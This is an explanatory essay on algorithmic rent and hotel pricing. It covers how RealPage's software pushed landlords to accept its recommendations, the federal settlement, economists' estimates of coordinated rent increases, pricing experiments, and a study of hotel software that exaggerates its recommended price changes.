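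The reasons went to a pricing advisor, normally a RealPage employee. Managers were supposed to finish their review by 9:30 a.m., and the advisor put the agreed rents into effect within an hour. If the advisor disagreed with a refusal, or if the manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the matter went to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. McLaughlin and Spiess's model penalizes only people who turn out wrong, but here a manager could face an awkward conversation with a superior before anyone knew who was right.

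A RealPage manager described the advisors to a customer as part of a system of "checks and balances", and the customer agreed that the system stopped property managers from acting on emotion. Such a check could be useful, because a manager with empty flats may cut rents too quickly, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm they overrode. But the check applied mainly to people who disagreed with the software, since a manager who accepted a bad recommendation didn't have to explain why.

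Some large landlords employed their own revenue managers instead of using RealPage's advisors. RealPage required these employees to take its course, which lasted several days and ended in a written exam. They also had to observe and lead pricing calls with property managers. So even when the person reviewing a refused recommendation worked for the landlord, RealPage might have taught them how to judge the refusal.

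Landlords who used RealPage's advisors also agreed to quote rents only from the software, to design leasing agents' commissions around revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy. Occupancy matters because empty flats are often the first sign that rents are too high. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 96 of them at $2,000, which brings in $192,000 a month. At $2,100 it lets only 93, but revenue rises to $195,300. By the agreed measure the increase has worked, and the three extra empty flats don't count against it. The landlord may be right to prefer the extra $3,300, but if the number of empty flats keeps growing, the revenue figure can hide it for some time.

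One customer complained to RealPage about the pressure, describing the design as "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

Managers who questioned a recommendation did not always rely on their own judgment. In September 2021, a property manager at Cortland, one of the landlords in the case, phoned two competitors to ask their rents on larger flats before deciding how to respond to YieldStar's recommendations.

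### What the auto-accept limits allowed

YieldStar and AIRM also had an auto-accept setting. By default, it applied a recommendation if the rent changed by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change these limits or switch the setting off. They could also choose partial auto-accept, which moved the rent as far towards the recommendation as the limit allowed. With a daily limit of 4%, a recommended increase of 5% became an increase of 4%.

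According to internal documents that the Department of Justice quotes, RealPage told its staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new customer started. Its training material described a longer plan to build enough trust that customers would allow very wide limits and, in effect, accept every recommendation. If a landlord didn't want auto-accept, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never approve a change. The landlord seemed to give up nothing, but the advisor then only had to persuade them to widen a limit, which is easier than persuading someone to hand over pricing to a machine.

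Landlords also discussed these settings with each other. In January 2018 the director of revenue management at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor and one of the country's largest landlords, how the company used auto-accept. Greystar's director sent her its standard daily and weekly limits and the days it used auto-accept.

Under a limit of 8% a week, rent increases can compound, because each one starts from the previous week's rent. A flat that costs $1,500 could go up to $1,620 after one week and $2,041 after four. The default settings would therefore allow a rise of about 36% in four weeks without anyone approving a change.

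This is a ceiling, not an observed rise. The rent would reach it only if the software recommended the maximum every week, but flats at those rents would soon stand empty, and the software would start to forecast lower ones. Over a full year, the same limit would let the rent rise to about $82,000 a month. Rents stay well below that because tenants won't pay so much and the software responds to their refusal. The weekly limit contributes very little.

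A more realistic problem is a long run of small increases. If the software raises the $1,500 rent by 0.5% every day, the first increase is $7.50 and the last one in a four-week period is less than $9. Each increase is a sixth of the daily limit, and the weekly total of about 3.6% is less than half of the weekly limit. Yet after 28 days the rent is $1,725, 15% more than at the start. The increase may be justified if demand has grown, but the limits can't show whether it is, because they compare today's rent only with the rent a day or a week ago. A limit on the change over three months would at least have prompted someone to review the increase.

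### How often landlords followed the recommendations

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted an average of 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The Department of Justice also reports how many rents fell within wider bands:

| Distance from the recommendation | Share of rents | Band around a recommended $2,000 |
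|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% | $1,980 to $2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | nearly 60% | $1,950 to $2,050 |
| Within 5% | more than 85% | $1,900 to $2,100 |

In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that landlords adopted up to 90% of the recommendations, a much higher figure. The two figures could both be right, because "up to 90%" is a maximum, and some landlords could have accepted nearly every recommendation while the national average stayed below 50%. The 90% would also be close to the government's own figure if adoption included any rent within about 5% of the recommendation. But it is a poor guide to what a typical landlord did, and comparing it with the 40–50% requires knowing how close a rent had to be to count.

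In its announcement of the settlement, RealPage quoted one of its lawyers, Stephen Weissman, who denied any wrongdoing and complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about its software. The narrow definition of acceptance helps the company's case, because under that definition landlords departed from at least half of the recommendations for new leases. But one RealPage employee argued that the size of the gap between the recommended and final rents was a better measure of how far customers had adopted the model than a count of acceptances and refusals.

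The employee had a point, because the 1% cut-off can misclassify a decision. Suppose the rent is $2,000 and the software recommends $2,100. A landlord with partial auto-accept and the default daily limit would charge $2,060. That is 1.9% below the recommendation, so it counts as a refusal, even though the software set the rent and nobody objected.

The government's wider bands have the opposite problem, because they can count refusals as acceptances. A manager who keeps the rent at $2,000 when the software recommends $2,040 has refused the whole increase, but the rent is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. If most daily changes are small, a manager could refuse every one of them on a given morning and still have nearly all the rents within 5%. Refusing for weeks would usually widen the gap, so the figure of more than 85% is some evidence that managers followed the recommendations, but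 much weaker evidence than it first appears.

A gap of 5% is also large in this business, coming to $1,200 a year on a monthly rent of $2,000. RealPage told prospective customers that access to competitors' lease records would help them outperform those competitors by 2–7%. A landlord could therefore set a rent within 5% of the recommendation and still miss most of the advantage RealPage was selling.

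A rent that exactly matches the recommendation doesn't prove influence, since an experienced manager might have chosen $2,030 anyway. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because YieldStar and AIRM still priced individual flats afterwards and could still use competitors' data to adjust for the length of the lease. The government argues that a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents that reflected private information about its competitors. In the earlier example, the manager who typed in $1,980 had no control over the extra $40. The pricing of individual flats may have had only a small effect by itself, and the complaint's acceptance figures don't measure it because they cover only floor plan rents.

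A manager who refuses a recommendation keeps the previous day's rent, which may itself be a recommendation the manager accepted earlier. Suppose the software recommends a 1.5% increase every day, and the manager alternates between accepting the increase and keeping the old rent. After two weeks the manager has refused half of the recommendations, which is about the national average, but the rent has risen by 11%.

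### The federal settlement

The government and RealPage filed their settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage paid the government no damages and did not admit wrongdoing. The terms, set out in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), gave RealPage 180 days to make most of the required changes to its software. In a separate case, a court approved nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

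RealPage may still offer auto-accept, but only if each customer sets its own limits. This requirement removes the 3% and 8% defaults but doesn't cap the limits a landlord can choose, so small increases can still add up in the same way.

The settlement also addresses the software's bias towards higher rents. The software limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, and it must now allow decreases as large as the increases. Customers must also be able to let recommendations fall as far below the range of market rents as they can rise above it. In the earlier example, a landlord whose software could go $50 above the top of the range would be able to let it go about $50 below the bottom.

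RealPage may no longer penalise or obstruct refusals, offer customers incentives to accept, or reward its own staff for getting customers to accept. Landlords may still use the software to record why their managers refused a recommendation, so a regional manager can keep asking for a written reason for every refusal, though RealPage can't require one. Pricing advisors can still discuss rents and settings with a customer, provided they rely only on public information and that customer's own data.

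RealPage can no longer use other landlords' private data when its software generates recommendations or the prices of individual flats. Previously, that data could affect a rent even after a manager had refused the recommendation. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease that is still in force. It may use data on competitors' rents to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. RealPage may not train any of the models to identify geographical differences within a state.

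One exception allows a building with too little history to use private data from another owner's building for up to two years, if its own owner has no comparable data available. The other building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for competing buildings. A second exception is that the ban on using competitors' data to generate rents doesn't cover information a landlord enters about its competitors, which is how LRO has always worked. RealPage can't share those entries with other landlords or train its models on them.

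The public has 60 days to comment on a federal antitrust settlement before a court can approve it. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit group that favours stronger enforcement, questioned whether the terms of RealPage's settlement would stop the company from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager", and asked the government to explain. The government received eight comments in all and stood by the settlement (Department of Justice, *Response to Public Comments*, 2026). It told the court that the terms fully resolved its concerns, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026).

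The terms make it much harder for landlords to learn about each other's current business through the software. They do less to reduce the risk that all its users make the same mistake, because competing landlords can still take recommendations from one model that RealPage trained on their pooled records. If that model misjudges demand, the error can reach all of them even when the data is old.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The approval ended only the federal government's claims against RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general told Charlotte's WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage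 Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

The government has since proposed settlements with two more of the landlords, with different rules for using RealPage's software. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, Willow Bridge would be allowed to use any pricing software that meets the terms RealPage accepted. The stricter terms the department proposed for Pinnacle in September would bar Pinnacle from using another company's pricing software if the software's algorithm was trained on other landlords' data of any age.

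## What the accepted recommendations did to rents

To test whether RealPage's software raised rents, which acceptance rates can't show, economists have compared buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings that did not, and estimated what landlords would have charged if each had priced alone. They estimate the extra rent at about $25 to $70 per flat per month. These are averages for all the flats in buildings that used the software, whether or not the manager accepted the day's recommendation.

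### Two ways software can change rents

Software can help a landlord react faster to changes in demand. If a large employer closes, a landlord who reviews rents twice a year may keep asking $2,000 while flats stand empty. Software that counts applications every night can recommend a cut within days, and an increase just as quickly when demand recovers. Tenants then pay less in a slump and more in a boom. Economists usually regard this as efficient, partly because fewer flats stand empty when demand is weak.

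Software can also recommend the rents that competing landlords would choose to maximise their combined profit. Suppose a building called North House has 100 tenants who each pay $2,000 a month and cost the landlord $1,400 a month to house. The markup, the gap between the rent and the cost of housing one more tenant, is $600. If North House raises its rent by $50, eight tenants leave. The landlord gains $4,600 a month from the 92 who stay but loses $4,800 in markup on those who leave, so the increase reduces its profit by $200 a month.

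However, two of the eight move to South House next door, whose landlord also earns $600 on each tenant, so the two landlords together gain $1,000. Software that maximised their combined profit would recommend the increase to North House and a similar one to South House, which would leave tenants with one fewer cheap alternative.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, worked out how to tell the two explanations apart. They use "coordinated pricing" to mean only that rents look like those of landlords maximising joint profit. They do not claim that anyone agreed to coordinate.

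| | Users compared with non-users in a slump | Users compared with non-users in a boom | Users' buildings as more neighbours adopt the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Joint pricing | Rents the same or higher, more empty flats | Rents the same or higher, more empty flats | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

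In a boom, landlords without the software are slow to raise rents, so their cheaper flats draw tenants away from buildings that use it. As more neighbours adopt the software and raise their rents too, a building that already uses it can charge more and fill more flats. In a slump, neighbours that adopt the software cut their rents sooner, so that building's rents and occupancy both fall. If landlords instead set rents jointly, rents rise and occupancy falls, because the higher rents drive some tenants out of the group's buildings altogether.

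### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim took their rent data from Moody's Analytics, which records the asking rents and occupancy of individual buildings. The data cover 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, with one observation a year. By 2019 they included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats. To find out who used pricing software, Calder-Wang and Kim searched conference surveys, software companies' press releases and landlords' social media pages. By their count, 25% of the buildings and 34% of the flats used it by 2019, nearly always YieldStar or LRO. All 20 of the largest management companies used it.

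They then compared users with non-users in the same city and the same quarter of its rent range. In 2009, the deepest year of the recession, users charged about 3.7% less than similar buildings without the software. By 2015 they charged about 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence of a faster response, since joint pricing gives landlords no reason to charge less than non-users in a recession. Users' occupancy was also about 0.4 percentage points higher that year, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. As a check, Calder-Wang and Kim predicted which buildings would adopt the software from how common it was in the other cities where each building's management company worked. Using this method, they estimated that users cut rents by about 16% in 2009 with no gain in occupancy. A cut that large should have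 filled a lot of flats, so its size is hard to believe, although this estimate also shows lower rents.

The data also list each building's management company as of 2019. If a building changed management companies, Calder-Wang and Kim may have counted it as using the software before it did, which would make the measured differences too small.

### Neighbourhoods where landlords shared a program

The higher rents during the recovery fit both explanations. To tell them apart, Calder-Wang and Kim compared users in census tracts (small neighbourhoods) where their neighbours had the same program with users in tracts where most neighbours did not.

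The economists estimate that if YieldStar's share of the flats in a tract rose from 20% to 50%, buildings already using YieldStar would charge about 1.2% more and their occupancy would be 1.2 percentage points lower. For LRO, the same change goes with rents 2.1% higher and occupancy 1.7 points lower. The share of flats using the other program made no clear difference. When the economists used larger postal areas instead of tracts, the pattern was weaker, and for YieldStar no longer statistically significant.

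A faster response can't by itself produce higher rents and more empty flats, and strong local demand would raise occupancy as well as rents. Rising costs could produce both without any joint pricing, if repair costs or property taxes went up most where the software was spreading. Calder-Wang and Kim think this unlikely but cannot exclude it.

The pattern was at least as strong among LRO's users, even though LRO used competitors' private data much less. If joint pricing explains the pattern, pooled private data cannot be the only cause of joint pricing. That matters for the federal settlement, which mostly restricts private data.

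### Testing for joint pricing

To deal with the problem of costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters choose a home in ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. The model accounts for rent, bedrooms, building age, and the household's income, age and size. They used it to estimate price elasticities, which measure the percentage of tenants that landlords lose when they raise rents by 1%. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% alone would lose about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only 1.3%.

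The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the markup each landlord would choose if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would choose if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit.
2. Subtract each markup from the actual rent. What remains is the cost of supplying a flat, according to that theory.
3. Check whether those costs vary with things that should not affect them, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

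The third step works because a building's running costs, such as heating, don't depend on whether a similar building stands next door. If a theory implies that costs change with the neighbouring buildings, its estimate of the markup is probably wrong.

In data from 2009 to 2017, a model of joint pricing among users of the same program fit better than a model of independent pricing. The test statistic was 2.21 for LRO and 2.82 for YieldStar, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence that users of one program coordinated with users of the other.

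This is the best evidence that shared software kept rents high, but the test only shows which of two theories fits better, and both could be wrong. The evidence is also weaker for the period after RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from competition, though it did favour some partial coordination. The purchase had no detectable effect on rents, even in places where it greatly increased RealPage's share. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate, which would explain the lack of effect, but so would the absence of any coordination.

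Few landlords were large enough to push up a city's rents alone. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The Department of Justice regards anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In Seattle, the flats in the data scored 61 when grouped by owner and 2,796 when grouped by pricing software.

None of this shows why the rents looked coordinated. RealPage could have programmed its software to maximise joint profit, but Calder-Wang and Kim also suggest that an ordinary statistical mistake could have had the same result. Rents are usually highest when demand is strong. An analyst who didn't account for this would see many tenants paying high rents in past leases and conclude that tenants care less about rent than they do. Software built on that analysis would make the same error everywhere, recommending rents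 that are too high.

If competing buildings all used the software, the mistake could be profitable. A landlord that reviewed hundreds of its own leases would then see good results and have no reason to complain.

### From $25 to $70 a month

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 joint pricing added $24.90 a month to the markup on the average flat priced with the software, or 1.4% of an average rent of $1,798. The added markup was below $9 in a quarter of places and above $36 in another quarter.

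RealPage's figures imply that its software priced about 4.2 million flats. At $24.90 a month per flat, that comes to $105 million a month. The paper, dated 18 February 2026, converts this to $1.5 billion a year, but twelve months at $105 million come to $1.26 billion.

Six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim presented slides at a Federal Trade Commission conference that put the extra markup at $53. The paper also includes this figure, as an estimate of what the markup might have been if YieldStar's and LRO's users had all priced as one group. Coordination is more profitable in a larger group because fewer of the tenants who leave one building move to a landlord outside the group. But the paper's tests found no significant coordination between the two sets of users, so $25 is the better supported estimate for 2019.

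In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023.

| Estimate | Who prices jointly | Extra rent per flat per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, main estimate for 2019 | Users of the same program | $25 | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | All of RealPage's customers | $53 | about $2.7 billion |
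| CEA, estimate for 2023 | Users of the same program | $70 | $3.8 billion |

The CEA assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, and did not test whether they did. Its figure therefore does not independently confirm theirs. The CEA also used average rents for whole cities instead of data on individual buildings.

The CEA's appendix explains the calculation. If the landlords of 20% of a city's flats use one program, they might charge $1,800 a month. The CEA used the 2024 draft, which gave elasticities of 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for all buildings together. It assumed that the elasticity for a group with 20% of the flats would be a fifth of the way from the first figure to the second, at 4.22. For a group maximising its profit, cost equals rent × (1 − 1/elasticity), which is about $1,373 here. If landlords with that cost priced alone,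 their elasticity would be 4.79 and they would charge about $1,736. Joint pricing therefore adds $64 a month.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since changed the two elasticities to 3.26 and 1.30, which raises the result of the same calculation from $64 to $109. This update would widen the gap between the CEA's estimate and their $25, so the older elasticities cannot explain why the CEA's figure is higher. The CEA called its results an indication of magnitude, not precise values. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate deserves more weight because it accounts for which buildings compete for the same tenants.

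According to both studies, their totals are probably too low, since landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. But the totals also leave out the effect of adjusting rents faster, which sometimes helped tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 49% too high in 2009–2011, because those landlords were slow to cut rents, and 29% too low in 2016–2019. In Seattle, the software on balance lowered its users' rents in 2009, when few landlords had it, and raised them in 2019.

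An extra 1.4% adds $28 to the rent of a flat that would otherwise cost $2,000. A property manager looking at a recommended rent of $2,028 could not have told that $28 of it came from joint pricing.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Shared information can change rents even if every landlord competes. A landlord who does not know whether demand will be strong might ask $2,000 in every season. With better information, the same landlord might ask $2,100 in a strong season and $1,900 in a weak one. Anyone who looked only at the strong season would see a $100 increase and might blame collusion.

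Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Their method works out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever each landlord knew about the market. If no plausible cost fits, the rents are too high for information alone to explain, and landlords must have had some way of punishing those who undercut the others. Calder-Wang and Kim, who designed the earlier test, both worked on this paper, so they evidently do not think that test settled the question.

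Other economists argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. In *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) model a market with a fixed number of apartments. If South House is full, North House can't lose tenants to it, so North House's landlord has nothing to gain from coordinating with South House's. In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues apply the model to American apartments, which were 94.3% occupied on average in February 2026, and conclude that the gain from coordination is "tiny".

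Froeb and Tschantz also argue that sharing occupancy data may intensify competition, because a landlord who sees that a competitor has many empty flats will cut rents to win tenants, and the competitor will respond. Better forecasts may lower rents too, they argue. A landlord who is unsure about demand sometimes keeps a flat empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more, and has less reason to do so when demand is easier to predict. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

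It is fair to criticise Calder-Wang and Kim's model for letting tenants choose full buildings. But with occupancy at 94.3%, there may be enough room. If one landlord alone raised rents by 1.4%, it would lose about 4.6% of its tenants by the model's estimates. Only about a fifth of those would go to another building in the data, so competitors would need to house about 1% more people, and 5.7% of their flats are empty.

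Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents rose and occupancy fell as the software spread through a neighbourhood. This is harder to reconcile with the other two arguments, because if shared data and better forecasts mainly made landlords compete harder, rents should have fallen and occupancy risen.

Doane and colleagues accept a rent increase of roughly 1.5% as the best published estimate, and try to explain why it is so far below the double-digit overcharges of a typical cartel. Across 4.2 million flats, an increase of $25 a month comes to more than a billion dollars a year, though they may well be right that the gain on each flat is small.

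### When people can refuse the advice

All these estimates depend on landlords mostly accepting the software's recommendations. An experiment suggests that being able to refuse recommendations can undo joint pricing, at least when refusing is easy.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, recruited 300 people in two German laboratories. Pairs of participants sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay up to 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 points a round. If one charged 3 while the other charged 4, the cheaper seller took every customer and earned 180. Each participant played five games, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

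The researchers supplied an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high by playing against other algorithms. It started at a price of 4. If the other seller undercut it, it dropped to 1 and stayed there until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. One hundred participants had no access to the algorithm, another hundred could let it set their prices for a whole game, and the remaining hundred could ask for its recommendations and override them in any round.

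On average, 53% of those who could delegate did so, while 82% of those offered recommendations took them. This fits the earlier finding that people use an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. The market price, which is the lower of the two sellers' prices, was nevertheless lowest among those offered recommendations:

| Option available | First game | Fifth game | Average over all rounds |
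|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

When both sellers delegated, the price was always 4. Often only one did, and in 44 of 127 such markets the other seller kept exploiting the algorithm by charging 3 in one round, 1 in the next to end the punishment, and then 3 again. This earned the exploiting seller an average of 105 points a round, less than the 120 available from charging 4, but left the opponent with only 15. The researchers think these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about earning points. Sellers who had delegated and lost out this way had good reason not to delegate again.

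Participants who received recommendations sometimes charged less than recommended and sometimes more. They followed a recommendation of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game, and otherwise usually undercut it. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32–43% of cases. Each attempt to skip this low-price punishment prolonged it, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1.

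Property managers had much less freedom than the experiment's participants. They had to justify in writing any recommendation they refused, and a nearly full building could not win the whole market by cutting its rent. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that RealPage's customers charged less than it recommended. But it shows that a program that keeps prices high when it deals with copies of itself can still lower them once people can intervene.

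Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people play in groups of three. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Some received advice that was biased downwards by 8.25 units, the difference between the competitive quantity of 24.75 and the 16.5 that would maximise joint profit. Each person saw a different number with the same bias, and nobody told the participants about the bias.

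By the last of 25 rounds, people with the biased advice produced about 21.5 units, compared with about 25 for those with unbiased individual advice and nearly 28 for those with none. People with the biased advice earned significantly more than people without advice. They also seemed to earn more than people with unbiased individual advice, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The games differ in several ways, and undercutting is less profitable when firms choose quantities. Still, the difference in results fits what participants could see. In the German experiment, they knew that the algorithm was trying to keep prices at 4, and many took advantage of it. In the other experiment, the bias was hidden in advice that looked tailored to each participant, and they partly followed it. A property manager who received a recommendation of $2,030 was more like the participants in the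 second experiment.

### The renters' settlements and state law

The renters' settlements of nearly $360 million resulted from lawsuits that began in late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Nashville approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 that Strupp reported. The approval ended the renters' claims against the companies that settled. Doane and colleagues note that the settlements included no admission of wrongdoing and that no judge had found that anyone broke antitrust law.

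The sum equals about three and a half months of extra rent by Calder-Wang and Kim's main estimate, or five weeks by the CEA's. Both sides also had to consider the risk of losing at trial, so the sum doesn't measure the harm.

That risk was considerable for the renters. Courts normally treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its effects, but here the court chose the "rule of reason", under which a judge or jury weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), one reason was that landlords had not fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm. Managers' overrides thus helped the defendants in court, even if they did little to lower rents. At a trial, the renters would probably have had to prove the harm with estimates like the ones above, and the defendants could have pointed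 to the lower rents of 2009.

New York has also restricted rent-setting software, and RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds. Doane and colleagues describe the law as a ban on algorithmic pricing in rental markets and object that it treats all such software as suspect. Calder-Wang and Kim are much more worried about coordination, but they also want regulators to preserve the benefits of faster pricing. A complete ban would remove both the extra markup and the quicker rent cuts that tenants received in the recession.

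## Managers who ignore or change much of the advice

A firm can also lose money because its staff follow too few recommendations. A slightly outdated price costs a hotel little on any one day, but the small losses add up across several kinds of room and hundreds of future dates. RealPage pressured its customers to accept its recommendations. A European company that recommends prices to small hotels appears to have exaggerated to get its clients' attention.

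### How nine hotels set their prices

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied nine of the company's hotel clients in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023; final version in *Management Science*, January 2026). The company, which stayed anonymous, gave them about 14 months of records, with almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices and about 60,000 bookings. Eight of the hotels were in resorts and one was in a city. They had about 50 rooms each, and the families who ran them could spend only a small part of the week on prices. None was next door to another client, so the joint pricing that economists suspect among RealPage's customers is unlikely to explain the results.

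The software recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, using bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. A recommended price changed about once a week. Managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days, so a typical price stayed the same while the recommendation changed four or five times.

In the one-third of records where the price had initially matched the recommendation, managers who changed the price copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time. They did so 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Across all records, the figures were 67% and 86%.

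The 95% overstates how often these managers followed the recommendations because it counts only the days on which they changed something. On days when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they changed the price only about 14% of the time, so measured by the day, they accepted about one large recommendation in seven.

In the remaining 16% of changes, managers entered their own price. These prices had a pass-through of 0.72, meaning that when the software recommended a 10% increase, managers raised the price by 7.2% on average. In the full records, the pass-through was only 0.54.

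Lack of time seems to be the main reason for the delays. One hotel made 47% of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, though nothing suggests that demand for its rooms changed mainly on Tuesdays. Accepting recommendations was also quicker than choosing other prices, because a manager could accept a set of them with one click but had to open another screen to enter prices by hand. On days when managers copied the recommendations for at least a whole week of arrivals, they changed an average of 118 prices, compared with 73 on other days.

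### Why exaggerating can pay

Garcia and colleagues explain these habits with a model in which changing a price costs the manager time or attention. The best price depends on three pieces of information. The software has one of them, such as a surge in bookings. The manager can recall the second quickly, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave, while the third takes real thought. The manager then deals with each price in steps:

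1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and decides whether to look into it. Leaving the price alone takes no effort.
2. A manager who looks into it recalls the easy information, at some cost in attention.
3. The manager either copies the recommendation or makes a further effort to work out the third piece of information and sets a price by hand.

The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price that is 10% off costs 25 times as much as one that is 2% off. Managers therefore have more reason to look when the recommendation is far from the current price. Even very busy managers look when the gap is large, and they then tend to copy the recommendation because they have no time to think. This would explain why managers copied large changes more often than small ones.

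The company that designs the software wants managers to change prices more often than they find worthwhile. Hotels pay it a fixed fee, but it advertises how much its clients' revenue has grown, so it wants their prices to be right and bears none of the effort of changing them. One way to get managers to change prices more often is to exaggerate every recommended change.

Suppose a room costs €200 and the software's data show that the best price is now €220, an increase of 10%. By the model's estimate for the nine hotels together, the software exaggerates changes by a factor of 1.2, so it recommends an increase of 12%, to €224. A manager who accepts this price charges €4 too much, while one who keeps the old price charges €20 too little, an error 25 times as costly.

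If an honest recommendation of €220 gave the manager a 10% chance of acting that day, the average squared error would be 0.9 × 20² = 360. If the recommendation of €224 raised the chance to 11%, the average would be 0.89 × 20² + 0.11 × 4² ≈ 358. In this example, exaggerating reduces the average squared error if it raises the chance of acting above about 10.4%. A much larger exaggeration would attract more attention but cause larger errors when managers copied it, so the designer chooses the exaggeration that balances these two effects.

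Managers in the model know roughly how much the software exaggerates. One who sets the price by hand reads a recommended 12% as a real 10% and adjusts from there. The designer can't easily stop exaggerating, because managers would keep discounting the recommendations, reading an accurate 10% as 8.3%, until they learned that the recommendations had changed.

A pass-through of 0.72 might suggest a larger exaggeration, since 1/0.72 is 1.39. Garcia and colleagues arrive at 1.2 because managers don't set prices by hand at random. They are most likely to make the effort when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, and this lowers the pass-through even if the software exaggerates only a little. For individual hotels, the estimates range from about 1.08 at the city hotel to 1.67 at one of the resorts. (The paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 1.05 to 1.5.)

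The software exaggerated price cuts about as much as price increases, so its recommendations were not too high or too low on average. Comparing average recommended prices with average actual prices would therefore not have revealed the errors. But the errors still reduce profit, because a hotel loses money both when a room is €4 too expensive and when it is €4 too cheap.

### What the delays cost

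Garcia and colleagues measured the managers' contribution against the profit a hotel would lose by never changing its prices instead of always charging the best price. They estimate that managers who received recommendations reduced this loss by only 1–2%, or by up to about 3% if their time is treated as free. Without recommendations, managers would have reduced it by less than half a percent.

Letting the software set every price would have reduced the loss from wrong prices by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, compared with never changing a price. If never changing a price cost a hotel €100,000 a year, its managers would have reduced that loss to €98,000 or €99,000, and the software would have reduced it to between €64,000 and €96,000. The percentages are shares of this loss, not of revenue, and the study does not convert them into euros.

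About 80% of the gain from delegating pricing to software comes from changing prices more often. About a tenth comes from ending the managers' exaggeration, and the rest comes from processing information without effort. Even software that exaggerated as the managers did would have cut the hotels' loss by up to 33%.

Delegating pricing to the software would still leave most of the loss in place, because in every hotel the manager could potentially know more than the software. In the model, the 4–36% is also the software's share of the information that determines the best price. A manager with unlimited time would easily do better than the software, and Garcia and colleagues warn that three of the hotels would lose a lot of local knowledge by delegating. But the managers of these hotels rarely had time to use what they knew, so the software effectively controlled most prices, which economists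 call having real authority.

None of the hotels delegated its pricing, so the 4–36% is a calculation that depends on the model. The model assumes that the designer cares about the hotel's profit, that the software multiplies every change by the same factor, and that managers have correct beliefs about that factor. It also attributes managers' reluctance to change prices to the effort of paying attention. If they were avoiding changes that would annoy guests, some of the delays would have been good for business. Garcia and colleagues think this less likely, since guests can't tell whether a manager copied a new price or worked it out, yet managers behaved as if working it out took much more effort than copying it.

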